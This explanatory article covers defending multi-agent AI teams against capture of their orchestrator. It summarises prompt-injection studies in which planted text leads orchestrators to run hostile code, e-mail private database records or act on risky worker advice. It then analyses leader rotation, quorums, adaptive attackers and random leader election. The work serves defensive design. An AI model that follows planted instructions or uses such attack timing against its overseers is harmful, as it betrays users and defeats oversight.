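# Protecting multi-agent AI systems when an attacker takes over the agent in charge

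## What does an orchestrating agent do, and what does an attacker gain by controlling it?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. Each agent is a language model that can use tools to read web pages, open files, run programs or send messages, and it chooses which of these to do next. In many such systems one agent, the orchestrator, splits the user's task into parts, instructs the other agents (the workers) and combines their results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding products, let a main agent hand work to sub-agents, and open-source frameworks such as AutoGen and CrewAI supply ready-made teams of agents.

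This design concentrates power in the orchestrator, so an attacker who controls it can steer every worker without attacking any of them. Engineers of databases, blockchains and robot teams have long dealt with similar problems. Their work suggests limiting the damage by moving the leading role between agents at random, hiding the leader among decoys, or having several candidates do the leader's work and then choosing at random whose work counts. How well these methods carry over to language-model agents depends on what an orchestrator does and how attackers gain access to it.

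### One task, step by step

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studies a typical AutoGen team made up of an orchestrator, a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a code executor. A user might ask this team to find public records of river levels, write a program that picks out the worst flood of each decade, run it and report the answer.

The orchestrator writes a plan based on the user's request and a short description of each worker. It asks the web surfer to find and download the records. The web surfer replies with the file's location and confirms that the download succeeded. The orchestrator adds this to its record of the task, asks the file surfer how the columns are laid out, passes the answer to the coder and gets a program back. It then decides whether the code executor should run the program and whether anyone should check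 it first. If the program crashes, the orchestrator receives the error message and may send it to the coder or try another approach. Finally, it writes the reply that the user sees.

Much of the information the orchestrator reads is second-hand, reported by its workers. Triedman and colleagues separate data (the river levels) from metadata (status reports, error messages, notes on progress), and the metadata largely determines which agent acts next. The orchestrator also tends to have more information than any other agent in the team. In the set-up described in *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), only the orchestrator has a complete view, and no worker knows that the other workers exist. This limits the harm a captured worker can do on its own, but it makes the orchestrator a single point of control. Other frameworks let workers see more. In AutoGen, for example, workers see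 part of the history of what the others have done.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the orchestrator's authority into four decisions: who receives the work (scope), who checks it (verification), whose recommendation the orchestrator takes (adoption), and who may change anything (execution). In the systems they tested, the orchestrator could not alter files itself; every change went through a worker it had authorised. An attacker who captures such an orchestrator can use every tool the workers already have, skip the check, and tell the user that all went well.

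### Misleading the orchestrator

An attacker can capture an orchestrator in three broad ways: by misleading it through what it reads, taking over its software or keys, or silencing it. Nearly all the experiments test the first, which requires the least access because the attacker only has to place text where some agent will read it. The software stays intact, but the orchestrator gives the attacker's orders without recognizing them as the attacker's.

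Triedman and colleagues showed how this can happen in a team like the one above. A worker opens planted content that is disguised as an error report and recommends an unsafe step. The worker passes the recommendation on in an ordinary status report, and the orchestrator, which trusts its workers' reports, tells the code executor to carry it out. Security engineers would call the orchestrator a confused deputy, meaning a trusted party that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

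They ran the web-based version of the attack against five team designs from three frameworks, 60 times for each pairing of design and model. With GPT-4o, the hostile program ran in 58 to 90 per cent of attempts, depending on the design. GPT-4o teams never ran such a program when the user asked them to directly. The model's refusals gave little protection against the attack because the request reached the orchestrator in a form it had no reason to refuse.

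The figures of 58 to 90 per cent come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and are a poor guide to current systems. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 as orchestrator and Codex with GPT-5.6-sol. Each system had the modest task of answering a two-choice question about an invented story, using a folder of files that included forgeries. When Opus 5 searched the folder itself, a set of forged documents misled it in 1 of 180 runs. When it had to rely on a report from its sub-agent, the cheaper model Haiku 4.5, they misled it in 75. For Codex, with a forged expert's note, the corresponding counts were 0 and 44 of 180. With sub-agents as strong as the orchestrator, the count fell back to 0 or 1 in 180, so delegation itself was not the main problem.

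The pattern does not hold for every forgery. A false correction notice misled GPT-5.6-sol in 172 of 180 runs even when it read the files itself, so delegation could raise the rate only slightly. Plain commands addressed to AI readers failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, and the attack did not work in a code repository, where one search is enough to check a claim. An attacker also gains much less from a wrong answer in a reading test than from running a hostile program on the user's machine.

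Naik and colleagues tested an orchestrator with one worker that queried a company database and another that sent e-mail. Access controls kept private records from users without clearance. The attacker planted text in a public table. When a cleared user later asked an ordinary question that retrieved this text, the database worker could fetch the private records and get the orchestrator to have them e-mailed out. Over 3,000 runs per model, GPT-4.1-mini leaked about once in every 4 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20 and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56, depending on the database's size and how much the attacker knew about it. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked under only one condition, about once in 500 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked in the basic set-up, but it failed once in 78 to 500 questions in a variant where the attacker wanted the records copied into the public table.

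In their mixed teams, with Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the workers, the attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini, the weaker model, had paraphrased the planted text in a way that hid its purpose, so nothing suspicious reached Sonnet 4. This agrees with Wang and Mannby's result on newer models. It is also a problem for any defence that replaces the orchestrator, since the new one gets its reports from the same workers.

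An attacker can also try to influence which workers the orchestrator trusts. Mao and colleagues built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator has four workers, one with a risky goal and three loyal to the user. They collected 27,826 valid runs across 16 combinations of orchestrating model and agent software, with models including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. In some tasks, false labels made a worker from another developer's model family appear to belong to the orchestrator's own, or the reverse. Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky worker's response from 25.9 to 74.6 per cent. The effect on the team's actions was smaller. The risky response determined what the team did in 25.3 per cent of tasks with reversed labels, compared with 18.1 per cent with true ones.

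Their best-known finding is that when one worker gave risky advice and another contradicted it, orchestrators still acted on the advice in 72.0 per cent of cases, averaged over the 16 systems (range 48 to 100 per cent). This figure covers only runs in which a contradiction appeared. When orchestrators were free to consult as few workers as they liked, 73.2 per cent of tasks produced no contradiction. A language model did the judging, and it agreed fairly well but not perfectly with human experts.

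In runs where the orchestrator heard from all four workers, the risk spread in 13.4 per cent of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 56.5 per cent if it came after. Once a dangerous action had gone through, the harm remained in 96.1 per cent of cases, so replacing the orchestrator afterwards would often be too late. In a trial with one model, Minimax-M3, proof that the workers' labels were genuine increased the final harm under all three kinds of agent software. Mao and colleagues' explanation is that proof makes a label more persuasive, but a worker with a genuine label can still give bad advice.

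An attacker can disrupt a central planner just by altering a worker's description of itself. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026), doctored text in a database worker's description changed how the planner used the terminal and web workers. One version pushed the planner to divide tasks too little, which cut the team's task completion rate from 84.31 to 72.55 per cent.

### Taking over the software or keys, and silencing

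An attacker who controls the software the orchestrator runs on does not have to persuade a model of anything. They can issue any instruction that the orchestrator's permissions allow, read its memory, rewrite its record of the task and give different workers different information. If agents sign their messages with secret cryptographic keys, anyone who copies the orchestrator's key can give orders in its name from another machine, even after the original software is clean again, until someone revokes the key.

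The experiments above mislead the orchestrator but don't take it over. Mao and colleagues, for instance, give the attacker no access to the permissions or the surrounding software. But misleading an orchestrator can lead to takeover. The hostile program in Triedman and colleagues' tests opens a remote terminal on the machine where the agent team's code runs. If the orchestrator runs on that machine too, the attacker may be able to reach its memory and keys.

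An attacker can also simply silence the orchestrator, which is easier but gains less. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) assumes that a compromised agent can ignore a task, delay it for any length of time, or send any message. An outsider might get the same effect as silencing by flooding the orchestrator with traffic. In the river example, work would stop after the web surfer finished its download, but no records would leak and no hostile program would run. Delay is harder to notice than silence because calls to a language model are often slow anyway. If the system responds to silence by appointing a new leader, the attacker can also influence when the leadership changes.

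### Doing without an orchestrator

One possible response is to have no orchestrator. In a sequential arrangement, the agents act in a fixed order, so the web surfer always acts before the file surfer, even when its turn isn't useful. In a decentralised arrangement, no agent holds the overall plan. Each agent chooses which one goes next, or they all communicate directly.

Running the agents in a fixed order did not help against Triedman and colleagues' web attack. For three of the four models they tried, the attack succeeded more often against the sequential AutoGen team than against Magentic-One, AutoGen's most elaborate orchestrated design. With GPT-4o, the success rates were 73 per cent against the sequential team and 58 per cent against Magentic-One.

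Two other studies compare all three arrangements. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models on 300 attack cases, in teams of four specialists for law, finance, healthcare, education and news. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) examines a different danger, a malicious user who asks the team itself to do harm. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The *TAMAS* figures are unweighted averages of the ten models' results in AutoGen, and the *Architecture Matters* figures are for GPT-4o.

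| Attack | Central | Sequential | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted in what agents read (Kavathekar and colleagues) | 27.4 | 56.4 | 51.8 |
| One agent with hostile instructions (Kavathekar and colleagues) | 43.6 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Harmful request, web browsing (Hagag and colleagues) | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Harmful request, writing code (Hagag and colleagues) | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| Harmful request, desktop use (Hagag and colleagues) | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

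No arrangement of agents was safest in every case. Using an orchestrator roughly halved the success rate of attacks that relied on planted text, but it made little difference when one of the agents was hostile. In web browsing, the arrangement with an orchestrator did worst, probably because each specialist saw only an instruction to click or fill in a form and could not tell the purpose of the overall task. Agents without an orchestrator saw the full request and refused more often, though they also completed fewer harmless tasks.

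Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a second framework, CrewAI, where the average safety scores of the central and sequential teams were almost equal, at 37.09 and 35.98 (higher is safer). The averages are close largely because of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored far above the others in both arrangements and higher in the sequential team than in the central one. Each of the other six models scored better in the central team, though sometimes only slightly. Kavathekar and colleagues also call the orchestrator a single point of failure, which seems right as a description of the design, but their main results contain no separate figure for a captured orchestrator. Most of the models in both studies are old, and newer ones may narrow the differences. GPT-5.4, for example, completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browsing tasks however Hagag and colleagues divided the roles.

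### Electing and replacing a leader

Distributed computing offers a middle way, in which one agent is in charge at a time but the role can move. The leader is the agent currently in the orchestrator's role, and the candidates are the agents that could hold it. The agents choose a leader from among the candidates through a procedure called leader election. Each leader serves for a term, and terms are usually numbered so that workers can ignore a deposed leader's orders, which carry an old number.

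At the end of a term, a handover passes the role to a new leader, along with its memory and permissions. In the river example, the new leader needs the plan, the file's location, a record of which programs have already run, and the right to call the code executor. The old leader has to lose that right. If the memory contains a planted report, the new leader receives that too.

The number of agents an election needs depends on how they may fail. An agent with a crash fault stops or falls silent, but it sends no false messages. An agent with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different agents or colluding with other faulty ones. An attacker who completely silences an agent causes what looks like a crash fault, and one who takes over its software or keys can cause a Byzantine fault. A misled orchestrator runs its program correctly but still gives harmful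 orders, so it is safest for the other agents to treat it as Byzantine too.

To settle a vote, the agents fix a quorum, the number of them that must agree before a decision counts. Let there be n agents, of which at most f are Byzantine, and let the quorum be q. The faulty agents may refuse to vote, so the honest ones must be able to reach the quorum without them:

q ≤ n − f

It must also be impossible for two leaders to win the same term. Any two groups of q agents share at least 2q − n members. Up to f of these may be faulty and vote both ways, so the overlap has to contain at least one honest agent, who votes only once:

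2q − n ≥ f + 1

Substituting the largest allowed quorum, n − f, into this condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1, so the smallest team that can withstand f Byzantine agents has 3f + 1 members.

With f = 1, that means four agents, A, B, C and D, and a quorum of three. Suppose D is the captured one and promises its vote to both A and C. If B supports A, then A has three votes and C has two, so only A becomes leader. If D stays silent instead, the other three can still reach the quorum. Without B, the quorum can be no more than two, or D could block every election by staying silent. But then D can vote for A in one conversation and for C in another, so both believe they have won and the code executor receives orders from two leaders. If agents could crash but not lie, two quorums would need to share only one agent of any kind, and n = 2f + 1 would be enough, which is three agents for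 one fault.

The rule assumes that messages can be late by an unknown amount, so an agent can't tell whether another agent is silent or just slow. If delays have a firm limit and messages are signed, fewer agents can sometimes be enough.

A quorum of this kind guarantees only that there is one leader, so D can win a valid election and then give harmful orders for a whole term. The team could also require a quorum for dangerous steps, so that three of the four must approve before the code executor runs anything, but this helps only if the voters judge independently. If all four run on the same model and read the same forged report, one piece of planted text may mislead all of them, and a team designed to tolerate one faulty agent (f = 1) would then have four (f = 4).

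*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes Byzantine fault tolerance as one of the foundations of distributed security, but notes that agents communicating in free-form language fall outside the threats it was designed for. A program can count votes from honest databases because they return the same value when given the same input. Honest language models may word the same plan differently, or disagree about it for innocent reasons, so their votes are easiest to count when they choose from a short fixed list, such as the candidates to lead the next term. Byzantine fault tolerance also assumes that no more than a fixed number of agents, f, are compromised, and an attacker who can pick new targets while the system runs may exceed that limit.

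## What can an attacker do who chooses targets as the system runs?

The threat from an attacker depends on what they know and when they have to commit to a target, as well as on f, the limit on how many agents they can capture. In a team with a single leader, the attacker's knowledge and timing can matter more than f.

### Attackers by what they know and when they act

Klonowski, Kowalski and Mirek (2017), in *Ordered and Delayed Adversaries and How to Work against Them*, define several such attackers precisely. In their setting, p machines must complete t small tasks while sharing a radio-like channel, on which a message gets through only if exactly one machine transmits. The attacker can crash at most f machines but cannot make them lie.

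An oblivious attacker decides before the run starts which machines will crash and when. A weakly adaptive attacker also chooses f machines in advance, but can watch the run before deciding when to crash them. In a team of AI agents hosted on five machines, this could be someone who has already broken into two of them and is waiting for the right moment. This attacker cannot crash a leader running on one of the other three.

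Kowalski and Mirek (2019), in *On the complexity of fault-tolerant consensus*, show how much having to choose targets in advance limits an attacker when n processes must agree on a value and some may crash. If the attacker must name half of the processes in advance, the expected number of communication rounds stays below a fixed number however large n becomes. If the attacker can choose as the system runs, the expected number of rounds grows as √(n/log n).

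Choosing targets during the run gives the attacker no advantage if the system makes no random choices. As Kowalski and Mirek point out, the attacker can simulate the whole run beforehand, see which processes will matter and target those. A permanent orchestrator is the simplest example, because anyone who knows the design knows which agent to target.

A strongly adaptive attacker, also called fully adaptive, sees each random choice as the machines make it and can immediately crash any machine. Its only restriction is the limit f. Klonowski and colleagues also define attackers who must crash machines in a set order, which roughly fits an attacker who has to capture the web surfer before reaching the orchestrator.

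Delay weakens a fully adaptive attacker considerably. A c-round-delayed attacker can choose any target at any time, but the crash happens c rounds later and the attacker can't change the target in between. On the shared channel, any reliable algorithm needs on the order of t + p√t machine steps even if nothing crashes. A fully adaptive attacker can force an extra p × min(f, t) steps, whether or not the algorithm uses randomness. With a delay of one round, Klonowski and colleagues found an algorithm that needs on the order of t + p√t log² p steps, regardless of how many machines crash. These formulas describe growth in large systems, so they can't be used to calculate the number of steps for a team of five agents.

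In *Hybrid Consensus*, Pass and Shi (2017) apply the same idea to an attacker who takes over machines. The attacker issues an order to corrupt a target, and τ rounds later can read its memory and control what it does. For agents, τ is the takeover time, the delay between choosing a target and controlling it. The attacker is fully adaptive when τ is zero and has targets fixed from the start when τ is infinite.

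Other designs justify or measure the delay differently. *Solida* (2016), a blockchain protocol run by a changing committee, assumes that bribing a participant or infecting a clean machine takes so long that the target will have left the committee before the attack succeeds. *Dynamic Probabilistic Reliable Broadcast* (2023) measures the delay by how many broadcasts the other processes complete, so the attacker's progress depends on how busy the system is.

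A mobile attacker can also release one machine and move to another. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, introduced this attacker by analogy with a spreading computer virus. It infects only a fraction of the machines in any round but may infect every machine over time. Their model assumes that defenders find infections as fast as new ones appear. That is a strong assumption when the infection is a misled language model that shows no sign of a fault.

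Tolerating an attacker who can move between agents takes more agents. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2016) compares models in which the attacker moves between rounds. One requires more than 6f processes to reach agreement. Another, in which a process regains control of its messages once the attacker leaves, requires more than 5f. If the attacker controls one agent at a time (f = 1), the first model needs seven agents and the second needs six, compared with four under the 3f + 1 rule.

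*Beyond Leaderless* (Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues, 2026) considers a single attacker who can both take over machines and silence them by crashing them, with a total budget of f. A takeover is permanent, so the attacker never gets that unit of budget back. A crash takes effect immediately, and the attacker can release the machine and get the unit back after a short wait. A separate, smaller budget limits how many crashes can count at once. This model seems sensible for agent teams too, since flooding an agent with traffic is usually quicker and easier to undo than taking over its software.

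### Withdrawing a message after it has been sent

Suppose the leader of the river-records team warns its workers not to run a suspicious program, and the attacker captures the leader a moment later. Whether the warning still arrives depends on the model.

In *Communication Lower Bounds for Cryptographic Broadcast Protocols* (2023), once an agent has begun sending in a round, all its messages for that round arrive, because the attacker can't capture it until it has finished and the network delivers every message. In *Beyond Leaderless*, a crash can interrupt the leader partway through sending, so the coder may get the warning while the code executor does not, but messages already sent are not lost.

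*Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) considers two stronger attackers. One can take over the leader right after it sends a message and make it send a contradictory one in the same round, though the original still arrives. The other can also erase the original, a power the paper calls after-the-fact removal. An attacker who controls the routers that carry many machines' traffic might have this power.

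The name seems to come from the 2018 paper, but the idea is older. Since a 2001 framework for analysing protocols, cryptographers have commonly assumed that an attacker can capture a sender before its message is delivered and replace that message, according to *Must the Communication Graph of MPC Protocols be an Expander?* (2023).

After-the-fact removal makes agreement expensive. Abraham, Chan and colleagues proved that any protocol that withstands it, even a randomised one, must send on the order of f² messages on average. Their proof extends an older one by Dolev and Reischuk for protocols without randomness, which is easier to follow:

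1. Take a group of f/2 machines. If the group receives at most (f/2)² messages in total, at least one member receives no more than f/2. With f = 20, for example, 100 messages to ten machines leave at least one with ten or fewer.
2. The attacker captures the senders of those messages, at most f/2 machines, and blocks what they send to that member. The attacker also controls the rest of the group, which brings the total to no more than f.
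3. The isolated member hears nothing and has to settle on a value anyway. The attacker picks a case in which the others settle on the opposite one, so agreement fails.

In a randomised protocol, the attacker can't work out beforehand who will write to the isolated machine. But an attacker with after-the-fact removal can wait for a message to leave, then capture its sender and erase the message.

Protocols in which only a few randomly chosen machines speak send far fewer messages, so they can't be secure against this attacker. Abraham, Chan and colleagues built protocols of this kind that withstand adaptive capture, but only if nobody can erase messages. Similarly, hiding a leader until it speaks achieves very little if the attacker can capture it at that moment and erase what it said.

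A slow network can have the same effect. *Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience* (2018) shows that when messages can take any length of time to arrive, an adaptive attacker can in effect remove the messages a machine sent in the round when it was captured. In an agent team, the most likely way to do this is probably to control the queue or shared log that carries the agents' messages. If workers collect their instructions only every minute or so, the attacker has up to about a minute to delete an instruction before a worker reads it.

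Abraham, Chan and colleagues call an attacker strongly adaptive if it can erase messages, while Klonowski and colleagues use the term for one that can choose any target during the run. "Weakly adaptive" also has two meanings, so a claim of security against a strongly or weakly adaptive attacker is hard to interpret without knowing which definition is used.

### Why a limit on captured agents says little about the leader

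Under the 3f + 1 rule, a hundred agents can tolerate 33 dishonest voters, but the rule doesn't protect them from a captured leader. A mobile attacker can capture each new leader without ever holding more than one agent at a time, so even a limit of f = 1 allows this attack.

*Albatross* (2019) presents a blockchain protocol in which participants take turns producing blocks. It describes the simplest adaptive attack as repeatedly capturing whoever has the next turn and having them produce nothing, which stops all progress. *Beyond Leaderless* proves that one crash is enough to halt the single-leader version of its protocol if the attacker can move the crash from one participant to another.

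An attacker who can't release agents can also do a lot of damage within the limit. With 33 captures and six-minute terms, they could capture each new leader for 33 terms in a row, or more than three hours, if each takeover is instant. Committees have the same weakness. As *Solida* notes, a committee may be small compared with the whole population, so capturing all of it may use only a small share of the captures allowed.

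A limit on the share of the system an attacker may capture can fail completely when takeover is instant. Pass and Shi study open networks, where anyone can start new machines. If the takeover delay τ is zero, an attacker can capture honest machines, shut them down and start replacements between one round and the next. The machines it shuts down no longer count as part of the network, so the attacker never exceeds the limit. If the delay is positive, targets count against the limit from the moment the attack on them begins, so the attacker can no longer do this without using up part of its permitted share.

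### A simple model of notice, term and takeover time

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Let a leader's term begin at time 0 and last for T. The attacker learns who will lead at a time L before the term begins (the notice), starts the attack at once and needs the takeover time D to gain control. They therefore gain control at time D − L. If the term is still running, they keep control for the remaining T − (D − L). As a share of the term, this is

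(T + L − D) / T

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1.

Suppose the takeover time D is 10 minutes and each term lasts 6 minutes. With no notice, the leader steps down 4 minutes before the attack would succeed, so the attacker controls none of the term. With 6 minutes' notice, the attacker gains control at minute 4 and keeps it for the last 2 minutes, or one third of the term. With 10 minutes' notice or more, the attacker is in control from the start. The table gives the attacker's share for other term lengths, with D still at 10 minutes.

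| Length of term | No notice | 6 minutes' notice | 10 minutes' notice or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 minutes | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 60 minutes | 83% | 93% | 100% |

A fixed leader is like one with a very long term. If an attacker starts at the beginning of a day and needs 10 minutes to take over the leader, it controls the leader for the remaining 99.3 per cent of that day. Slowing the takeover helps much less than it does when terms are short.

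If the rotation schedule is published well in advance, the attacker has more notice than a takeover requires and can already control each leader when its term begins, however short the terms are. *Beyond Leaderless* similarly argues that rotation doesn't help against mobile crashes if the attacker can follow it.

The notice and the term together must last no longer than the takeover time (T + L ≤ D) to keep the attacker out entirely. If the system announces each leader one term ahead, then L = T, and a term can last at most half the takeover time, or 5 minutes in the example. *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021), a survey of blockchains that divide their work among committees, gives essentially the same condition. In many of these systems, new members reveal themselves in one period and serve in the next, so takeover has to take longer than two periods. The survey found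 no discussion of takeover time in any of the existing designs.

Less obvious rules can also give an attacker notice. According to the survey, if a committee always replaces its longest-serving members first, an attacker does best to target the newest, who will stay longest. In *Albatross*, the block before each turn determines who has it, and that participant can act without consulting anyone, so the attacker gets almost no notice. But if a turn fails, the system waits longer for each successor, so after capturing the first participant, the attacker has one waiting period to capture the second and two to capture the third.

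An attack on Albatross would have to succeed within seconds. An orchestrator's term can hardly be that short, because even one step of its work can take several calls to a language model. Agent teams would therefore depend more on takeovers taking a long time or on the attacker getting very little notice.

### What the model leaves out

The formula measures how long the attacker has control, but some minutes of control matter much more than others. In *Beyond Leaderless*, a term lasts three times the maximum message delay. If takeover takes one such delay and the attacker has no advance notice, the formula gives them control for two thirds of the term. But the leader's only important act is to send a proposal at the start, and the others are already voting by the time the attacker gains control. An orchestrator gives instructions throughout its term, so even a few seconds of control may be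 enough to have the code executor run a hostile program.

The takeover time also depends on the kind of attack. If flooding an agent takes 30 seconds and capturing its software takes 10 minutes, an attacker with no advance notice of which agent will lead can't give any orders during a 6-minute term but can silence the leader for 92 per cent of it. Planted text doesn't fit the model well, because the attacker can leave a forged report in a folder days earlier without knowing which agent will lead. The report takes effect when the current leader reads it or a worker passes it on.

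The model covers a single takeover attempt, but an attacker may be able to run several at once. If the schedule is public, a takeover takes 10 minutes and each leader's term lasts 6 minutes, an attacker who can work on only one agent at a time completes three takeovers in 30 minutes. The team goes through five leaders in that time, so the attacker controls at most three of every five terms. To control every term, the attacker would need to run two attempts at once, or ten if terms lasted 1 minute. Short terms can therefore still help under a public schedule if the attacker's resources are limited.

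An attacker with no notice of who will lead can also start attacking every candidate at once. In a team of four, this gives them all four agents after 10 minutes. Pass and Shi count a target against the attacker's limit from the start of the attack, so a limit of one agent would rule this out, but a real attacker may have no such limit.

The model's biggest omission is probably what happens to agents captured earlier. With no notice and 6-minute terms, the attack on the first leader succeeds 4 minutes after its term ends. The model scores this as zero, but the attacker now has an agent that may lead again. A former committee member in a large open blockchain may not return for a long time, but in a team of four that takes turns, a former leader returns 18 minutes after stepping down, and the attacker then has its whole term. An attacker who captures one agent at a time and is never removed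 controls all four after 40 minutes.

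## How much does it help to choose the leader at random?

A published rotation schedule lets an attacker start trying to compromise each leader before its term begins. If the agents draw the next leader at random just before each term, the attacker gets almost no notice, and agents the attacker has already captured lead only when they happen to be drawn. Both benefits depend on nobody being able to predict or influence the draw.

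A company that runs all its own agents could have a separate server pick the leader, but an attacker who took over that server would choose every leader. The alternatives below spread the random choice over many machines.

### Committing to a number, then revealing it

Electricity grids have a problem much like that of agent teams, because one control centre usually coordinates the others. Kuraganti, Robert and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Hierarchy Framework for Enhancing Cyber Security of Control Center Applications*, proposed drawing the coordinator at random from N agents, which may be control centres or smart devices in the grid. The draw has four steps:

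1. Each agent picks an identity number and broadcasts it. All agents sort the identities into the same order.
2. Each agent secretly picks a number from 0 to N − 1 and a random string, and broadcasts a hash of the two. The hash works like a sealed envelope. The others can't read the number from it, and the agent can't change the number later without the hash failing to match.
3. Once every hash is out, the agents reveal their numbers and strings, and check each other's against the hashes.
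4. Everyone adds up the numbers, divides by N and takes the remainder, which gives the leader's position in the sorted list.

If five agents reveal 3, 0, 4, 1 and 4, the total is 12, and dividing by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Counting from 0, the agent with the third-smallest identity becomes leader. As long as everyone reveals, one honest agent with a truly random number is enough for a fair draw, whatever the others committed to.

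The last agent to reveal its number can work out the result before the others, and may refuse to reveal if the result doesn't suit it. Kuraganti and colleagues give no rule for handling a refusal, and the choice of rule matters a lot. Suppose an attacker has captured two of ten agents, and both wait until the others have revealed. In a fair draw, one of the two would lead 20 per cent of the time. But if the team counts a missing number as zero, the attacker can reveal both numbers, either one or neither, which gives it four totals to choose from. The agents' identities are public before anyone picks a number, so the attacker can pick its two numbers to make these four options as useful as possible. For eight of the ten possible remainders of the honest agents' total, at least one option then makes a captured agent leader, which raises the attacker's chance from 20 to 80 per cent.

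Expelling the silent agent and drawing again is safer. The attacker has a 20 per cent chance of winning the first draw. If that fails, it can sacrifice one agent for a one-in-nine chance in the second, which brings its total chance to 29 per cent. But this rule also expels honest agents whose messages arrive late, which could happen often with language models. *RANDGENER* (2023) is one of a family of designs that let the other agents work out a missing number through a deliberately slow calculation. Staying silent then delays the draw but doesn't change the result.

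In the grid design, a leader stays until a majority of the agents decides it is compromised. The agents then pick new identities and hold another draw. To detect corruption, they regularly challenge each other to compute a checksum of their program memory, broadcast the results and adjust a trust score for every agent. In a test on five small computers, the system identified a corrupted agent seven measurements after the corruption began, though this agent was supplying data and not leading. The scheme assumes that fewer than N/2 − 1 of the N agents are corrupted. Even then, there is a small chance that the honest agents end up trusting only the corrupted ones.

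A checksum can expose an attacker who has altered an agent's code, but not one who has misled the orchestrator with a planted report, because the orchestrator's software is unchanged. For language-model agents, it would therefore probably be unwise to rely on re-election after a detected compromise without also limiting the length of each term.

### Random beacons

A random beacon publishes a new random value at intervals, and the agents use a fixed rule to choose a leader from each value. According to the survey *SoK* (2022), nobody should be able to predict, bias or block a beacon's values, and anyone should be able to check them. Everyone, including the attacker, learns who the leader is at the same moment, so how much warning the attacker gets depends on how long the system waits between publishing a value and starting the leader's term.

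The Ethereum blockchain uses a beacon called RANDAO. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) explains that Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 slots of 12 seconds each. One participant, the proposer, leads each slot by adding a block of transactions. The proposer also signs the current epoch number, and the system mixes this signature into a running value. According to *RANDAO-based RNG* (2024), the value at the end of one epoch determines the proposers two epochs later. This gives an attacker at least 6.4 minutes' notice of every proposer.

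Proposers can't shop around for a convenient signature, because their key and the epoch number allow only one. They can only publish it or stay silent. A captured proposer in the middle of an epoch gains nothing from silence because, as *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) points out, the next honest signature redraws all the future proposers at random. The power lies with whoever holds the last slots. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) notes that someone who controls the last k slots can calculate 2^k possible outcomes and pick the best. If each outcome independently gives a particular later term to a captured agent with probability p, the attacker's chance of getting that term is

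1 − (1 − p)^(2^k)

With p at 20 per cent, this comes to 36 per cent for one final slot, 59 per cent for two and 83 per cent for three. A proposer that stays silent loses the reward for its block, which discourages casual manipulation. But the same work describes a contract that lets a proposer auction the choice of whether to stay silent, so someone who has captured no proposers could pay to influence the draw. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* models the case where some turns are worth far more than others. An orchestrator's terms would also vary in value, so an attacker might save the manipulation for a term in which the team handles passwords or payments.

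*DFINITY Technology Overview Series, Consensus System* (2018) describes a beacon that removes this choice. A group of n machines holds shares of a single signing key, and any t of them can sign together. Every combination of t machines produces the same signature, which serves as the random value, so a machine that stays silent doesn't change it. If f machines are captured, they can't predict the signature as long as f ≤ t − 1, and they can't block it as long as f ≤ n − t. The group therefore needs

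f + 1 ≤ t ≤ n − f

With ten machines and two captured, t can be anything from 3 to 8. If t were higher, the attacker could block a signature, and any restart or fallback would let the attacker bias the choice again. An attacker who moves between machines could still copy t key shares over time and calculate every later value, so a team facing this threat would have to replace the shares regularly.

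### Private lotteries

In a private lottery, the winner finds out before anyone else. The draw uses a verifiable random function, a keyed function whose output looks random to others until the key's owner reveals it with a proof. *Algorand* (2016), the design for a blockchain of the same name, calls this sortition, after the old practice of choosing officials by lottery.

*A Generic Sharding Scheme for Blockchain Protocols* (2019) describes a procedure for choosing a leader at random. Each participant takes a public random value, the seed, adds the name of the role to be filled and signs the result with a secret key. The participant then hashes the signature to get a number. If the number is below a fixed threshold, the participant may propose a block, and the proposer with the lowest number becomes the leader. Only the owner of the key can make the signature, but anyone can check it. *Blockchain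 Trilemma Solver Algorand has Dilemma over Undecidable Messages* (2019) explains that participants can't work out their own results early because the seed becomes available only when the previous round ends.

The winner prepares its block in secret and publishes it together with the proof that it won. An attacker who captures the winner after that can't change the block without also erasing messages already on their way. An orchestrator would benefit less from the lottery. The attacker still couldn't learn in advance who will lead, but the orchestrator's first instruction would reveal it as the leader while most of its work is still to come.

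A small team needs to set the threshold carefully. If each of ten agents has a one-in-ten chance of qualifying, no agent qualifies in 35 per cent of rounds. Raising the chance to three in ten cuts this to 3 per cent, but then several agents usually qualify, and the team has to wait to see which has the lowest number. For this reason, *Homomorphic Sortition* (2022) does not class Algorand's method as single-leader election. Picking exactly one hidden winner requires more cryptography.

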